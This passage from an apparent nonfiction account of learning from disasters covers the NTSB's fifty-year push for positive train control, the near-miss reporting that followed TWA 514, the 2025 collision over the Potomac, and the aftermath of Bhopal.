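The 82 percent figure leaves out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, these included 197 to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard for which the board considered the recipient's reply unacceptable. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had 62 of these, the FAA 60 and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) 38. The percentage also counts a minor change to a manual the same as a new system for an entire industry. And it depends on what the board is willing to call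 acceptable, as its best-known railroad campaign shows.

### Fifty years of positive train control

Positive train control slows or stops a train automatically when its crew fails to. Equipment along the track signals to a computer on the locomotive how fast and how far the train may go. If the engineer exceeds either limit, the computer applies the brakes. Federal law requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into track work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position.

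Automatic braking is much older than the NTSB. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) dates Congress's interest in it to 1906. In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install automatic stop or control devices on some of their lines. From 1947 regulators required such devices, or signals inside the cab, wherever trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more.

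In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, on a line without signals, killing four people and injuring 43. In its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the NTSB called this the first accident it had investigated that train control technology would have prevented. The board often dates its campaign for the technology to Darien, but Schanoes, a retired railroad manager, objects in *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* (2019) that the board asked for very little in its first recommendation, R-70-20. In the text Schanoes quotes, the board asked the FRA to "study the feasibility" of some form of automatic control at points where passenger trains meet other trains, and only if Congress gave the agency the necessary powers. The FRA looked into it and decided that the best system would cost too much. The NTSB then closed the recommendation as "acceptable action", although no railroad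 had to install anything.

Schanoes does not mention that the NTSB went further in 1971, when it recommended continuous cab signals on all mainline trains and automatic speed control on all passenger trains. In 1990 it put automatic train control on its first Most Wanted List, a public list of the safety improvements it considers most important. After a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided at Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996, killing 11 people, the NTSB asked the FRA to require automatic train separation on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger railroads.

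The FRA remembered the proposal, but answered in 1998 that the technology was expensive and that the cost might force passenger railroads to cut services, pushing travelers onto less safe forms of transport. *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (Peterman, 2008) reports an FRA advisory committee's estimates that equipping the largest railroads would cost between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years, and that avoiding accidents would save between $500 million and $850 million. In 2005 the FRA set performance standards for railroads that chose to install the system, but it did not require any railroad to install it.

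### Whether Congress needed another accident

In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch that someone had left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. Chlorine escaped from a damaged car and killed nine people. The Congressional Research Service lists this accident among the reasons members of Congress introduced a bill in 2007 to require positive train control.

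The House passed the bill 377 to 38 in October 2007, with a 2014 deadline for the largest railroads. The Senate passed a weaker version on August 1, 2008, which gave railroads with inadequate safety records until the end of 2018. Neither version set a penalty for missing the deadline. The Bush administration called a fixed deadline premature, and the railroads' trade association opposed it too.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. Investigators believe the engineer missed the signal while texting. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) puts the toll at 25 dead and 102 injured passengers. Less than five weeks later, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials. The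 law explicitly covered commuter railroads. The House had wanted the deadline a year earlier, and the Senate three years later.

Both chambers had voted for some kind of mandate before Chatsworth. The crash sped up the final agreement and probably made the law stricter than the Senate's bill. Without it, Congress might have passed a weaker law or run out of time that year. But the bill itself was partly a response to the deaths at Graniteville, so the NTSB's recommendations had not been enough without an accident.

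The law did not end the delays. In 2015 most railroads said they would miss the deadline, and Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment. In May 2015 a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight passengers. Two more fatal accidents, in Washington State in 2017 and South Carolina in 2018, happened where the system was being installed but was not yet working. Railroads met the requirement on December 31, 2020. Two weeks later the NTSB (2021) closed three related recommendations, the oldest of which dated from the Silver Spring collision. By then it had investigated 154 accidents that it believed positive train control could have prevented.

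### What the repetition achieved

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, credits the result to 50 years of "investigation, advocacy, and persistence", according to Metro Magazine's *NTSB Closes Recommendations on Preventing Rail Worker Fatalities*. The board's persistence kept the idea alive. Each new investigation could refer to the earlier ones, and when Congress wanted to act after Chatsworth, it already had a defined remedy and a long list of accidents to justify it. It is hard to measure how much this mattered, because the accidents that led the board to repeat its recommendation also put pressure on Congress.

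The repetition did not persuade the regulator, the FRA, which had the authority to insist but thought the cost too high. The NTSB had no such authority. People kept the lesson without acting on it, which is one of the failures that Kletz's cases illustrate.

The FRA's position had some merit. In 2009 it estimated that positive train control would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would prevent accidents costing $90 million a year. The roughly 150 accidents that the NTSB had counted by 2019 killed almost 300 people in 50 years, or about six a year. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in rail-related accidents, and about 95 percent were trespassers or people at road crossings, whom the system was not designed to protect. The same money might have saved more lives elsewhere. The NTSB can recommend the safest option without having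 to find the money, which helps it speak freely but also makes its advice easier to dismiss.

Schanoes also thinks the count of preventable accidents is misleading, because satellite positioning was not readily available to civilians until the 1990s. Railroads could not have bought the modern system in 1970, but they had simpler devices that could have prevented some of the same accidents. After the Darien collision, the railroad and its successor voluntarily installed centralized traffic control, cab signals and automatic speed control on that line. The line at Chatsworth had neither cab signals nor an automatic stop in 2008.

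Regulators still turn down recommendations. In June 2017 a train killed a track foreman in Queens Village, New York, where the crew relied on warnings of approaching trains to get clear of the track. The board asked the FRA to define when that method is unacceptable, and the FRA disagreed. According to the NTSB's *Letter to CEOs of the Class I railroads*, another accident, at Bowie, Maryland, led the board to specify the regulatory change it wanted. The board can also put a refusal on record if an accident follows. After the 2017 derailment in Washington State, it found that the FRA had missed an opportunity to improve safety by not acting on a recommendation for technology to help engineers work out where they were.

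### The wreckage of TWA Flight 800

The NTSB also used physical evidence to teach. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators recovered wreckage from the Atlantic and reassembled part of the airplane. After four years, the board determined that fuel vapor in the center wing tank had exploded. It could not determine for certain what ignited the vapor, but the evidence pointed to an electrical failure. Sharon Bryson, the agency's managing director, said the board's recommendations led to fundamental changes in aircraft design.

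The board moved the reconstruction to a hangar at its training center in Ashburn, Virginia, and used it in accident investigation courses for nearly 20 years. From 2015 to 2019 the NTSB trained an average of 2,622 people a year, including its own investigators and outsiders who work in transport safety and emergency response. This figure covers all its courses and does not measure how much anyone learned from the wreckage.

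The victims' families had agreed to this use on the condition that the NTSB never display the reconstruction publicly. In February 2021 the NTSB (2021) announced that it would stop using the wreckage that July and then destroy it. The lease on the training center was running out, and the agency argued that three-dimensional scanning and drone photography had made such a large reconstruction less relevant to modern investigators. It planned to scan the wreckage in detail and archive the data. It could not offer the airplane to a museum because of its promise to the families.

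Legal and logistical problems delayed the dismantling until 2023. WUSA9, a Washington television station, reported that contractors would leave no part recognizable. The training center closed the same year, which left the NTSB without a place to examine large wreckage. The agency has since begun limited work at a new building in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, which has room for bridge sections, pipeline segments and pieces of tank cars.

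## Near-miss reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA. The crash led to a national system for reporting near-misses, which has run for 50 years. In 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington at a spot where pilots, controllers and radar had recorded close calls for years.

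### The approach to Dulles

The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* describes how the crew of Flight 514 came to fly so low. Snow had closed their intended airport, so they diverted to Dulles. A controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12 when they were at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles out. The pilots thought this allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet, but the controller thought it meant they were now navigating for themselves and would stay clear of the ground.

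The approach chart added to the confusion. Its view from above showed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the stretch that included the mountain, but its side view covered only the last few miles, where 1,800 feet was safe. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, but after discussing it, the crew decided that the clearance meant it no longer applied.

The United crew had worked out their mistake after landing and reported it to their airline's new anonymous reporting program. United then reminded its pilots that "cleared for the approach" generally meant they were on their own. It also agreed with the Dulles tower that controllers would give this clearance only about 30 nautical miles out, and would then watch the flight on radar unless they had more urgent work. The agreement did not protect Flight 514, which got its clearance 14 miles too early from a controller who then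 stopped monitoring it.

Accounts differ on whether United reported the near-miss to the FAA. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) reports that the FAA was notified, while the FAA says United saw no need to take the matter further after speaking to the tower. Both may be true, because the FAA ran the tower and its staff there could have known about the near-miss without anyone at headquarters hearing of it.

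Poor dissemination is only part of the explanation. The NTSB found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misinterpreting air traffic terms, and listed the agency's failure to resolve the confusion as a contributing cause. A report from United would have given the FAA a frightening new example of a known problem.

After the crash, the FAA told controllers to state altitude limits when they cleared this kind of approach. It also ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an airplane gets too close to the terrain, whether or not the pilots have heard of Flight 514. The FAA credits these systems and their successors with helping to cut such crashes from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

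### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA can penalize pilots, so they have good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. In August 1975 the agency arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, to run a reporting program. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA funds it and grants legal protection to those who report, while NASA sets the policy and handles the reports.

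Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else in aviation can send in a report. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), specialists first screen it for hazards and alert the relevant organizations to anything critical. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove details that could identify the reporter, and add codes that make the account searchable. The public database goes back to 1988. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of excerpts and holds monthly safety teleconferences.

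Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a report to penalize anyone, although the program does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA can still pursue a violation it discovers through radar or another witness. NASA said in 1996 that it had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality.

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews pilots' reports. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. But the committee accepts only timely and sufficiently detailed reports of inadvertent mistakes, and it rejects those involving gross negligence, apparent crimes, alcohol or drug use, or falsification.

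ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures and eight about air traffic control. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts since the program began, or about one for every 280 reports.

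NASA sends alerts to organizations with the authority to fix the problem, but it cannot order them to act. It says the reports have influenced several reforms, including a 1981 rule against nonessential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the program has prevented.

### Why voluntary reports cannot give a rate

To calculate how often something goes wrong, a researcher needs the number of times it happened and the number of flights. Voluntary reports do not supply the first number, because people choose what to report. If an airport has 100 close calls in a year and pilots report 5 percent of them, there are five reports. If the airport has 50 close calls the next year, but a publicity campaign persuades pilots to report 20 percent, the number of reports doubles to ten even though close calls have halved.

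In March 1996, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 2,568 reports, of which 33 came from cabin crew, mechanics, the military and others combined. In February 2026, flight attendants alone sent 1,302. The increase shows that more kinds of people now use the system, but it does not by itself show that flying has become more dangerous.

Reports are better for learning how something went wrong. United's pilots could say what they thought their clearance meant, which no radar record would have shown. For the same reason, even one report can be worth acting on.

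### The collision on January 29, 2025

American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was arriving at Reagan National Airport from Wichita when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The controller had asked the jet's crew, on approach to runway 1, to switch to runway 33, which took the jet across the river.

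The helicopter was flying down the river on a published path called Route 4, which had a ceiling of 200 feet in that area, when it collided with the airplane at about 278 feet. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane descending normally to runway 33, and the gap shrank farther from the bank. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the ceiling kept them clear of airplanes, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do that.

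Controllers instead relied on helicopter pilots to see airplanes and stay clear of them. The Black Hawk's instructor pilot twice said the crew had the jet in sight and asked to keep their own distance, but the NTSB concluded the crew were unaware of the impending collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress, sets out the board's analysis of how this could happen. Another Army instructor said he sometimes answered controllers' calls about traffic before he had spotted it, if he knew it was far away. The board thought the Black Hawk's instructor probably had the same habit. It called this normalization of deviance, sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for gradually accepting a warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to disaster.

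The jet had a collision avoidance system with two levels of warning. A traffic advisory warns pilots that another aircraft is near, and a resolution advisory instructs them to climb or descend. The crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but the system did not indicate where to look, and PSA had trained its pilots not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. The system did not issue a resolution advisory because it suppresses them below 900 feet to avoid false alarms.

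### Fifteen thousand close encounters

Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 times when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. That figure overstates the number of near-collisions. Many of the pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight, and the radar data do not show whether they did. The 85 encounters in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are stronger evidence of near-collisions.

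Several organizations kept records of close calls between airplanes and helicopters in the area. Some contributed to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program, which pools data from more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

| Record | Period | Close calls | Average per year | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Public |
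| Airline pilots' reports to their companies | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 | Army |
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 | FAA, ASIAS |
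| Radar, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | about 26 | FAA, ASIAS |

The two totals of 85 match by coincidence. One is a count of pilots' reports and the other of radar tracks, and they cover different periods. Someone looking for close calls would have found about one a year in the public database and none in the Army's.

The few public reports were still informative. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter pilot had confirmed seeing the airplane and then appeared to turn directly into its path. In April 2024, another pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter with no warning from controllers, and suggested better separation between arriving airplanes and helicopters flying along the river.

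### Why nobody acted

In March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted Homendy saying that the FAA could have used the data "any time" and that its failure was "stronger than an oversight". She said the 15,214 encounters came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report shows that the count came from radar. If anything, this strengthens her criticism, because the FAA did not have to wait for anyone to report the encounters.

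An FAA computer system scanned radar data for risky encounters and passed the worst to human reviewers. It flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the accident. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter pilot who had agreed to stay clear of an airplane might not have broken one. The FAA used a second radar database mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved.

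In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for studying flagged encounters together and telling airports where the risks lay. It suspended the process after three months to revise it, and by January 2026 had still not put it into use nationwide. FAA rules also required a yearly review of every helicopter route chart, but the agency could not produce any record of these reviews for the Washington chart.

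Other organizations had less information. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports, as well as pooled airline data that typically arrived three to six months late, but it had no access to the FAA's radar counts. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or request the FAA's data. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. The NTSB could search the public database, but under a 2012 agreement it could ask ASIAS for information only about specific airline accidents, and the program's board had to approve each request.

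The collision-avoidance system suppresses resolution advisories close to the ground, so counts of them left out encounters at the height where the aircraft collided. By this common measure, Reagan National looked fairly safe. From February 2020 to February 2025, there were 13.9 advisories for every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, and it ranked 114th of 257. ASIAS analysts noticed some risk near two bridges farther from the runways but could not see the danger closer in, partly because about half of the airliners did not record the weaker warning.

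Control tower staff at the airport used safety reports to identify trouble spots, including the place where the aircraft later collided, and proposed changes to the helicopter charts. According to Homendy's testimony, they met resistance from the FAA's air traffic organization and achieved little. An outside specialist who spent nine months checking the tower's work also raised concerns about the helicopter routes with the tower's manager. The FAA's own employees had therefore found the pattern in the data and asked for a change, much as people had complained about approach clearances before 1974.

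### Earlier advice on cockpit alerts

Since January 2020, the FAA has required aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. The agency does not require ADS-B In, the receiver that shows pilots where other aircraft are. After two air tour airplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require both, with audible alerts, on air tours in crowded areas. It made a similar request in October 2023 for other small passenger operators. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more "at this time".

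Those recommendations concerned air tours and other small operators, not scheduled airlines, so Flight 5342 might still not have carried the receiver even if the FAA had agreed. The refusal matters more as evidence of how the agency judged the technology.

The NTSB simulated what the receiver would have done on the night of the collision. The jet's crew would have heard the first alert 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. A second alert would have come 35 seconds before it, 16 seconds earlier than the warning they actually received. The extra time matters because people are poor at spotting an aircraft on a collision course, which hardly moves across their field of view. In one model the board cites, a pilot's chance of seeing another aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight reaches 85 percent only 12 seconds before impact.

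The Black Hawk was not broadcasting its position. A military exemption for sensitive missions meant it did not have to, but its crew had switched the transponder to a mode that should have started the broadcast, and probably intended to start it. The NTSB found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no receiver. But receivers work best when every aircraft broadcasts, so the board wanted changes to both broadcasting and receivers. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have displayed the jet 48 seconds before the collision. They probably weren't looking at them while flying low at night in night vision goggles, and they could not have heard an alert over the noise.

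### Fifty recommendations and two bills

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations on January 27, 2026. It addressed 33 of the recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026) reports that the board attributed the collision to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airplanes, and to the agency's failure to review data and act on advice to move the helicopters.

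One recommendation is that the FAA define objectively when two aircraft are too close and publish a database of every such encounter and its location. Another is that the agency require ADS-B In wherever it already requires ADS-B Out, and a third is that the military do the same.

By then the Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which sought to expand the use of ADS-B. In the House, the bill needed a two-thirds majority under a fast-track procedure and fell one vote short. House committee leaders introduced a broader alternative, the ALERT Act, which they said was meant to address all 50 recommendations. Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to those leaders in February that the board could not support the ALERT Act because many of its provisions, including the one on ADS-B In, fell short of what the board had asked for.

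The House passed its bill in April by 396 votes to 10. This version would require collision-prevention technology on military aircraft by 2031, except fighters, bombers and drones, and set requirements for civilian aircraft. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Congress went into its August recess without reconciling the two bills. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but preferred to have direction from lawmakers. He argued for giving pilots better information quickly rather than waiting six or seven years for a perfect system.

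In November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal on civilian aircraft at an event organized by victims' families. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*, reports that the rules for the military were still in dispute. On December 7, 2026, Cantwell announced that four House and Senate committees had agreed on a final text, still called the ROTOR Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the bill would require ADS-B In and greatly narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting, which would no longer cover routine or proficiency flights. The FAA would also have to review helicopter routes nationwide. Both chambers still have to pass the text before the president can sign it.

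### From a stored warning to a used one

One helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered warnings in airliners. The information was specific to its own flights, and the operator could change how its pilots flew without anyone else's approval. Most of the records never reached anyone who could act on them so directly. Confidentiality makes it harder to get reports to such operators, because the details an operator would need to recognize its own aircraft may also identify the person who wrote the report. Radar data carry less of this risk because they do not depend on anyone admitting a mistake.

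Near-miss reports can reach the right organization and still lead to no action if it decides case by case which events matter. The FAA's reviewers looked at hundreds of flagged encounters one by one and found nothing that required action. A fixed definition of "too close", as the board proposes, would make it possible to set in advance how many such encounters trigger a review of the route. Someone would also have to answer for the result. The NTSB can count on a written reply from the transportation secretary, but the tower staff who wanted the charts changed had no similar way to make the FAA explain itself.

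It is easier after an accident to see which warnings mattered. The FAA oversees hundreds of airports, many with more collision warnings than Reagan National, and moving a helicopter route inconveniences the police, medical and military crews who use it. A threshold would sometimes force a costly review of a route that was safe enough. But a review of Route 4 need not have been expensive, because the 75-foot gap that persuaded the NTSB came from the FAA's own charts and the standard angle of descent. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the section of the route near the airport whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33, and three days later the FAA removed that section from its charts.

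## Bhopal and the memory of a chemical disaster

On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic pesticide ingredient, escaped from a factory in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The NTSB publishes one official account of the cause after an American air crash, but Bhopal has no account that all sides accept. Survivors, the company and the state still disagree about what happened, how many people died and whether the site is clean. Governments and engineers nevertheless drew lessons from the disaster, some of which became law. In 2008 an explosion at the factory's sister plant in West Virginia, 70 feet from a tank of MIC, tested how well those lessons had lasted.

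### The leak and the missing safeguards

The factory belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide and made a pesticide called Sevin. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the zoning allowed only light industry and commerce, and at first the plant merely mixed pesticides from imported ingredients. Competition then led the company to make the ingredients on site, which was more dangerous. By 1984 demand had fallen and the plant was running at a quarter of capacity. In July managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale, but no buyer came forward and production continued.

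At about 11 p.m. on December 2, an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in a storage tank. About a ton of water had entered the tank and was reacting with the MIC, giving off heat. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cool, but staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. The scrubber that neutralizes escaping gas had been off for three weeks, and the flare that burns gas before it can spread had been out of action for three months. At about 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way, and the gas drifted into the slum beside the plant. Hospital staff did not know which gas it was or what it did to people.

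Death tolls differ mainly because they cover different periods. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at 3,800. Other estimates for the first few days run as high as 10,000, with another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives a minimum of 5,479. Nobody is likely to settle the number now. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* explains that no structured program tracked survivors' health over the years. Many people also fled when the plant restarted to use up its remaining MIC and never returned.

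### The sabotage theory

Union Carbide's investigators reported in March 1985 that water had heated the tank. They complained that they had not been able to interview witnesses promptly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. Later that year, the company's chairman, Warren Anderson, told employees that a deliberate act was "the only plausible explanation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reports. A New York court was then about to decide whether to try billions of dollars in claims in the United States or India.

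The case for sabotage rested largely on ruling out other explanations. In *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, an employee who supported the theory said he could find no other way for the water to have entered the tank. Many experts thought it got in when workers carelessly washed filter equipment near a connected pipe. Another employee, Mukund, conceded there was "no direct evidence" of sabotage. Broughton writes that the company suggested both Sikh extremists and disgruntled employees as culprits, and that numerous independent sources disputed the theory. In 2005 Union Carbide's website still gave sabotage as the cause.

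Even if someone added the water on purpose, that would explain only how the reaction began. The refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare were there to contain a reaction whatever its cause, and the plant had been running without them before that night. A company that blames sabotage also learns a much narrower lesson. It will guard its tanks against employees but may not ask why it let a failing plant run without its safeguards.

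### Laws and professional practice

In 1986 the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, partly in response to Bhopal. Companies that hold hazardous chemicals have to give local planning committees the information they need to prepare for an accident. The law addresses one of the failures in Bhopal, where neither residents nor doctors knew what they were facing. But the law gives the committees no power to review a plant's safety program or take part in an accident investigation, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) points out. A few places adopted stricter rules. New Jersey passed a law on toxic catastrophes in 1986, and in 1999 Contra Costa County in California began requiring refineries and chemical plants to submit safety plans and undergo county inspections.

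To prevent accidents, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 directed the Environmental Protection Agency to require risk management programs at plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to write a process safety management standard. Under that standard, companies must analyze what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train operators and check equipment before starting it up. The amendments also created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents.

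In 1985, before Congress acted, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which brings companies together to write guidelines on preventing major accidents. Engineers who have never heard of Bhopal can follow these guidelines and the 1990 rules, but they can also complete a required analysis without thinking hard about the danger.

India also changed its laws. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists the Environment Protection Act of 1986, amendments to the Factories Act in 1987 and rules on planning for chemical accidents in 1996. From 1994 India required an environmental assessment before any large project was built. Broughton thinks economic growth still took priority over enforcement.

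Companies drew different lessons from Bhopal. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, major chemical corporations promised in the late 1980s not to apply lower safety standards in poorer countries. Kletz's former employer, ICI, paid more attention to safety at its Indian subsidiary, though Broughton says the subsidiary still fell short of ICI's British standards. The American company DuPont, which planned a nylon plant in Goa, negotiated a clause freeing it from all liability for an accident there. Local people protested for almost a decade, and DuPont never built the plant.

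### Bhopal in the classroom

Bhopal is a standard case in courses on process safety, the branch of engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. It suits teaching because so many separate decisions contributed to the deaths. Students can ask who should have had to approve draining the refrigeration unit, why so many people lived beside the fence, and why the tank was so large. Kletz had been telling engineers since the 1970s that what you don't have can't leak. The plant made MIC only to turn it into something else, and major German and Japanese companies would not store it in large tanks.

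*Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning, which helps show what a good lesson on Bhopal would cover. In single-loop learning, a company finds that a pipe broke and fixes it. In double-loop learning, it also asks which assumptions or policies let the pipe break, such as a decision to cut maintenance. A single-loop lesson from Bhopal is to keep water out of MIC tanks. A double-loop lesson is about how managers treat safety equipment at a plant that is losing money and that they expect to close.

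Wood and colleagues say that Bhopal forced the industry to question whether its methods were good enough, but they doubt that it has become much better at using old lessons. They list four major accidents in Europe and the United States between 2013 and 2020 in which companies failed to apply lessons from published reports. The lessons not applied in the 2020 accident at a chemical plant in Tarragona, Spain, included where to put a control room. Wood and colleagues judge learning by its results and did not test what engineers knew, so their list cannot show whether better teaching would have prevented these accidents.

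### Compensation and contamination

In 1989 Union Carbide accepted moral responsibility and agreed to pay the Indian government $470 million as a final settlement. The amount was based partly on a disputed estimate of 3,000 deaths and 102,000 permanent disabilities. By October 2003 the authorities had awarded compensation to 554,895 injured people and 15,310 relatives of the dead. If each award to a relative represents one death, the toll was about five times the settlement's estimate. Bereaved families received an average of $2,200. The Indian government later asked its Supreme Court to reopen the settlement and make the company pay more, but the court refused in 2023.

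The disaster also left a second dispute over contamination at the site. Broughton writes that Union Carbide never fully cleaned up the site and that toxic chemicals and heavy metals have reached the groundwater. Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, has maintained that the Indian subsidiary was responsible for the plant. edie's *Eighteen years on, new critical evidence on Bhopal disaster* describes internal documents suggesting that the parent company cut corners in the plant's design. Dow's *Site remediation* highlights a 2013 US appeals court ruling that Union Carbide was not liable for the contamination. The court called Bhopal "a wholly preventable disaster for which someone is responsible", but said the evidence did not show that Union Carbide was responsible.

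Waste remained at the abandoned factory for 40 years. In January 2025 the state government of Madhya Pradesh moved about 337 metric tons of it to Pithampur, near Indore, and contractors there finished burning it on June 30, according to IANS's *MP govt to explore public use of Union Carbide factory land* (2026). The courts had ordered the disposal and later examined what would happen to the ash. IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march* (2026) reports that survivors' groups want the state's pollution board to disclose what the burning released into the air, soil and water.

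Contamination that had already soaked into the ground remained after the waste was removed. Malviya (2026), in *Bhopal gas tragedy*, reports that campaigners cite studies showing contamination across at least 40 square kilometers. They have called for an independent assessment and want Dow to pay. The state has its own assessment under way, but Rashida Bee, a leader of one survivors' group, fears that officials will use it to declare the factory clean and then cover the buried waste with concrete.

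### A museum and a memorial

India marks December 2 as National Pollution Control Day in memory of the people who died at Bhopal, though the name mentions neither the city nor the company. In Bhopal, the anniversary is about the leak itself and is more contentious. On December 3, 2026, government offices there closed and ministers attended an interfaith prayer meeting, while four survivors' groups marched to the factory and burned an effigy of Dow. Organizers said that many more young people had joined the march than in previous years, according to IANS's *MP* (2026). If so, the protest is attracting people who do not remember the leak themselves, which it must do to outlast its founders.

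The state calls its own commemoration "Neelkanth Bhopal: From Tragedy to Development". At the 2026 event, the chief minister, Mohan Yadav, pointed to the burning of the waste and medical care that now reaches a third generation. He promised an online portal where residents could suggest uses for the 87-acre site. In July he had said that a hospital and a memorial would be built there, but the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reports that the final decision must wait for the pollution assessment and the courts. The state sees the waste as a problem it has largely solved, but survivors regard the disaster as still going on, and their groups call the memorial a cover-up.

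Survivors have also built their own memorial. It began informally in the early 2000s, became a museum in 2014, and closed in 2022 after the pandemic, according to *'Remember Bhopal Museum' reopens on 42nd anniversary of Gas Tragedy* (Bari, 2026). A new foundation, made up mostly of survivors and longtime supporters, inherited the collection and reopened the museum on December 2, 2026, with a temporary exhibition. One room holds photographs of the dead and their families' testimony, and another covers present-day illness and contamination. The collection survived the closure, but the closure shows that a museum that depends on a small organization can be as fragile as Kletz's newsletter.

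The museum also teaches engineering. A model shows the Bhopal factory beside the one at Institute, West Virginia, so that visitors can see the design differences that made the Indian plant less safe. By 2008, however, the owners of the Institute plant had also let some of its safeguards lapse.

### The explosion at Institute

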